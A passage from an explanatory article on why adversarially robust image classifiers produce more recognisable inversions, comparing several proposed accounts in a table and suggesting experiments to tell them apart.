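It is still uncertain whether adversarial training reduces superposition in real networks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that Gorton and Lewis used a different proxy for the number of features from *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), and that the two studies saw different trends. The superposition account also has to fit the decoder experiments, which recovered more detail from robust representations than from standard ones. It can if a robust network stores fewer features but in a form that is easier to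 read.

### What would tell the accounts apart

People often say that robust networks learn "robust features" and mean the features that people use. None of the accounts supports such a strong conclusion:

| Account | What it lets one infer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness as a prior | The features survive small changes that people ignore | Whether people use the same features |
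| Off-manifold robustness | The network responds mainly to differences found among real images | Whether these belong to the object or its background |
| Meaningful gradients | Robustness and meaningful gradients tend to occur together | Which of them, if either, is the cause |
| Lower Fisher information | The representation responds less to small changes | How much detail a search or decoder can still recover |
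| Superposition | Robust networks store features with less overlap | Whether people would have a name for those features |

The accounts also disagree about the faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues treat them as real information about the classes, which a standard network has good reason to use. In the simplest version of the off-manifold account, the patterns never varied in training, and the network's responses to them are left over. An artificial dataset could test these explanations by adding faint patterns that predict the label to every training image, then penalising the network only for responding to changes that never occur in the data. If inversions became recognisable while the network still used the added patterns, the leftover responses would be the main obstacle to recognisable inversions. If inversions stayed unrecognisable, the main obstacle would be the useful patterns.

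A different experiment would test the superposition explanation by reducing overlap without adversarial training. If overlap spoils the search, the resulting standard network should give recognisable inversions. The obvious method is to make the network wider, but this also adds capacity, which could itself explain an improvement. The survey identifies reducing overlap at a fixed network size, without losing accuracy, as an unsolved problem.

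Among adversarially trained networks, accuracy under attack only weakly predicts how well people recognise the metamers. Researchers could measure off-manifold robustness, likeness to the score, Fisher information and autoencoder error on the same set of existing networks, and see which predicts recognition best. LowpassAlexNet and VOneAlexNet would be a good pair to start with, since robustness doesn't explain the difference between their metamers.
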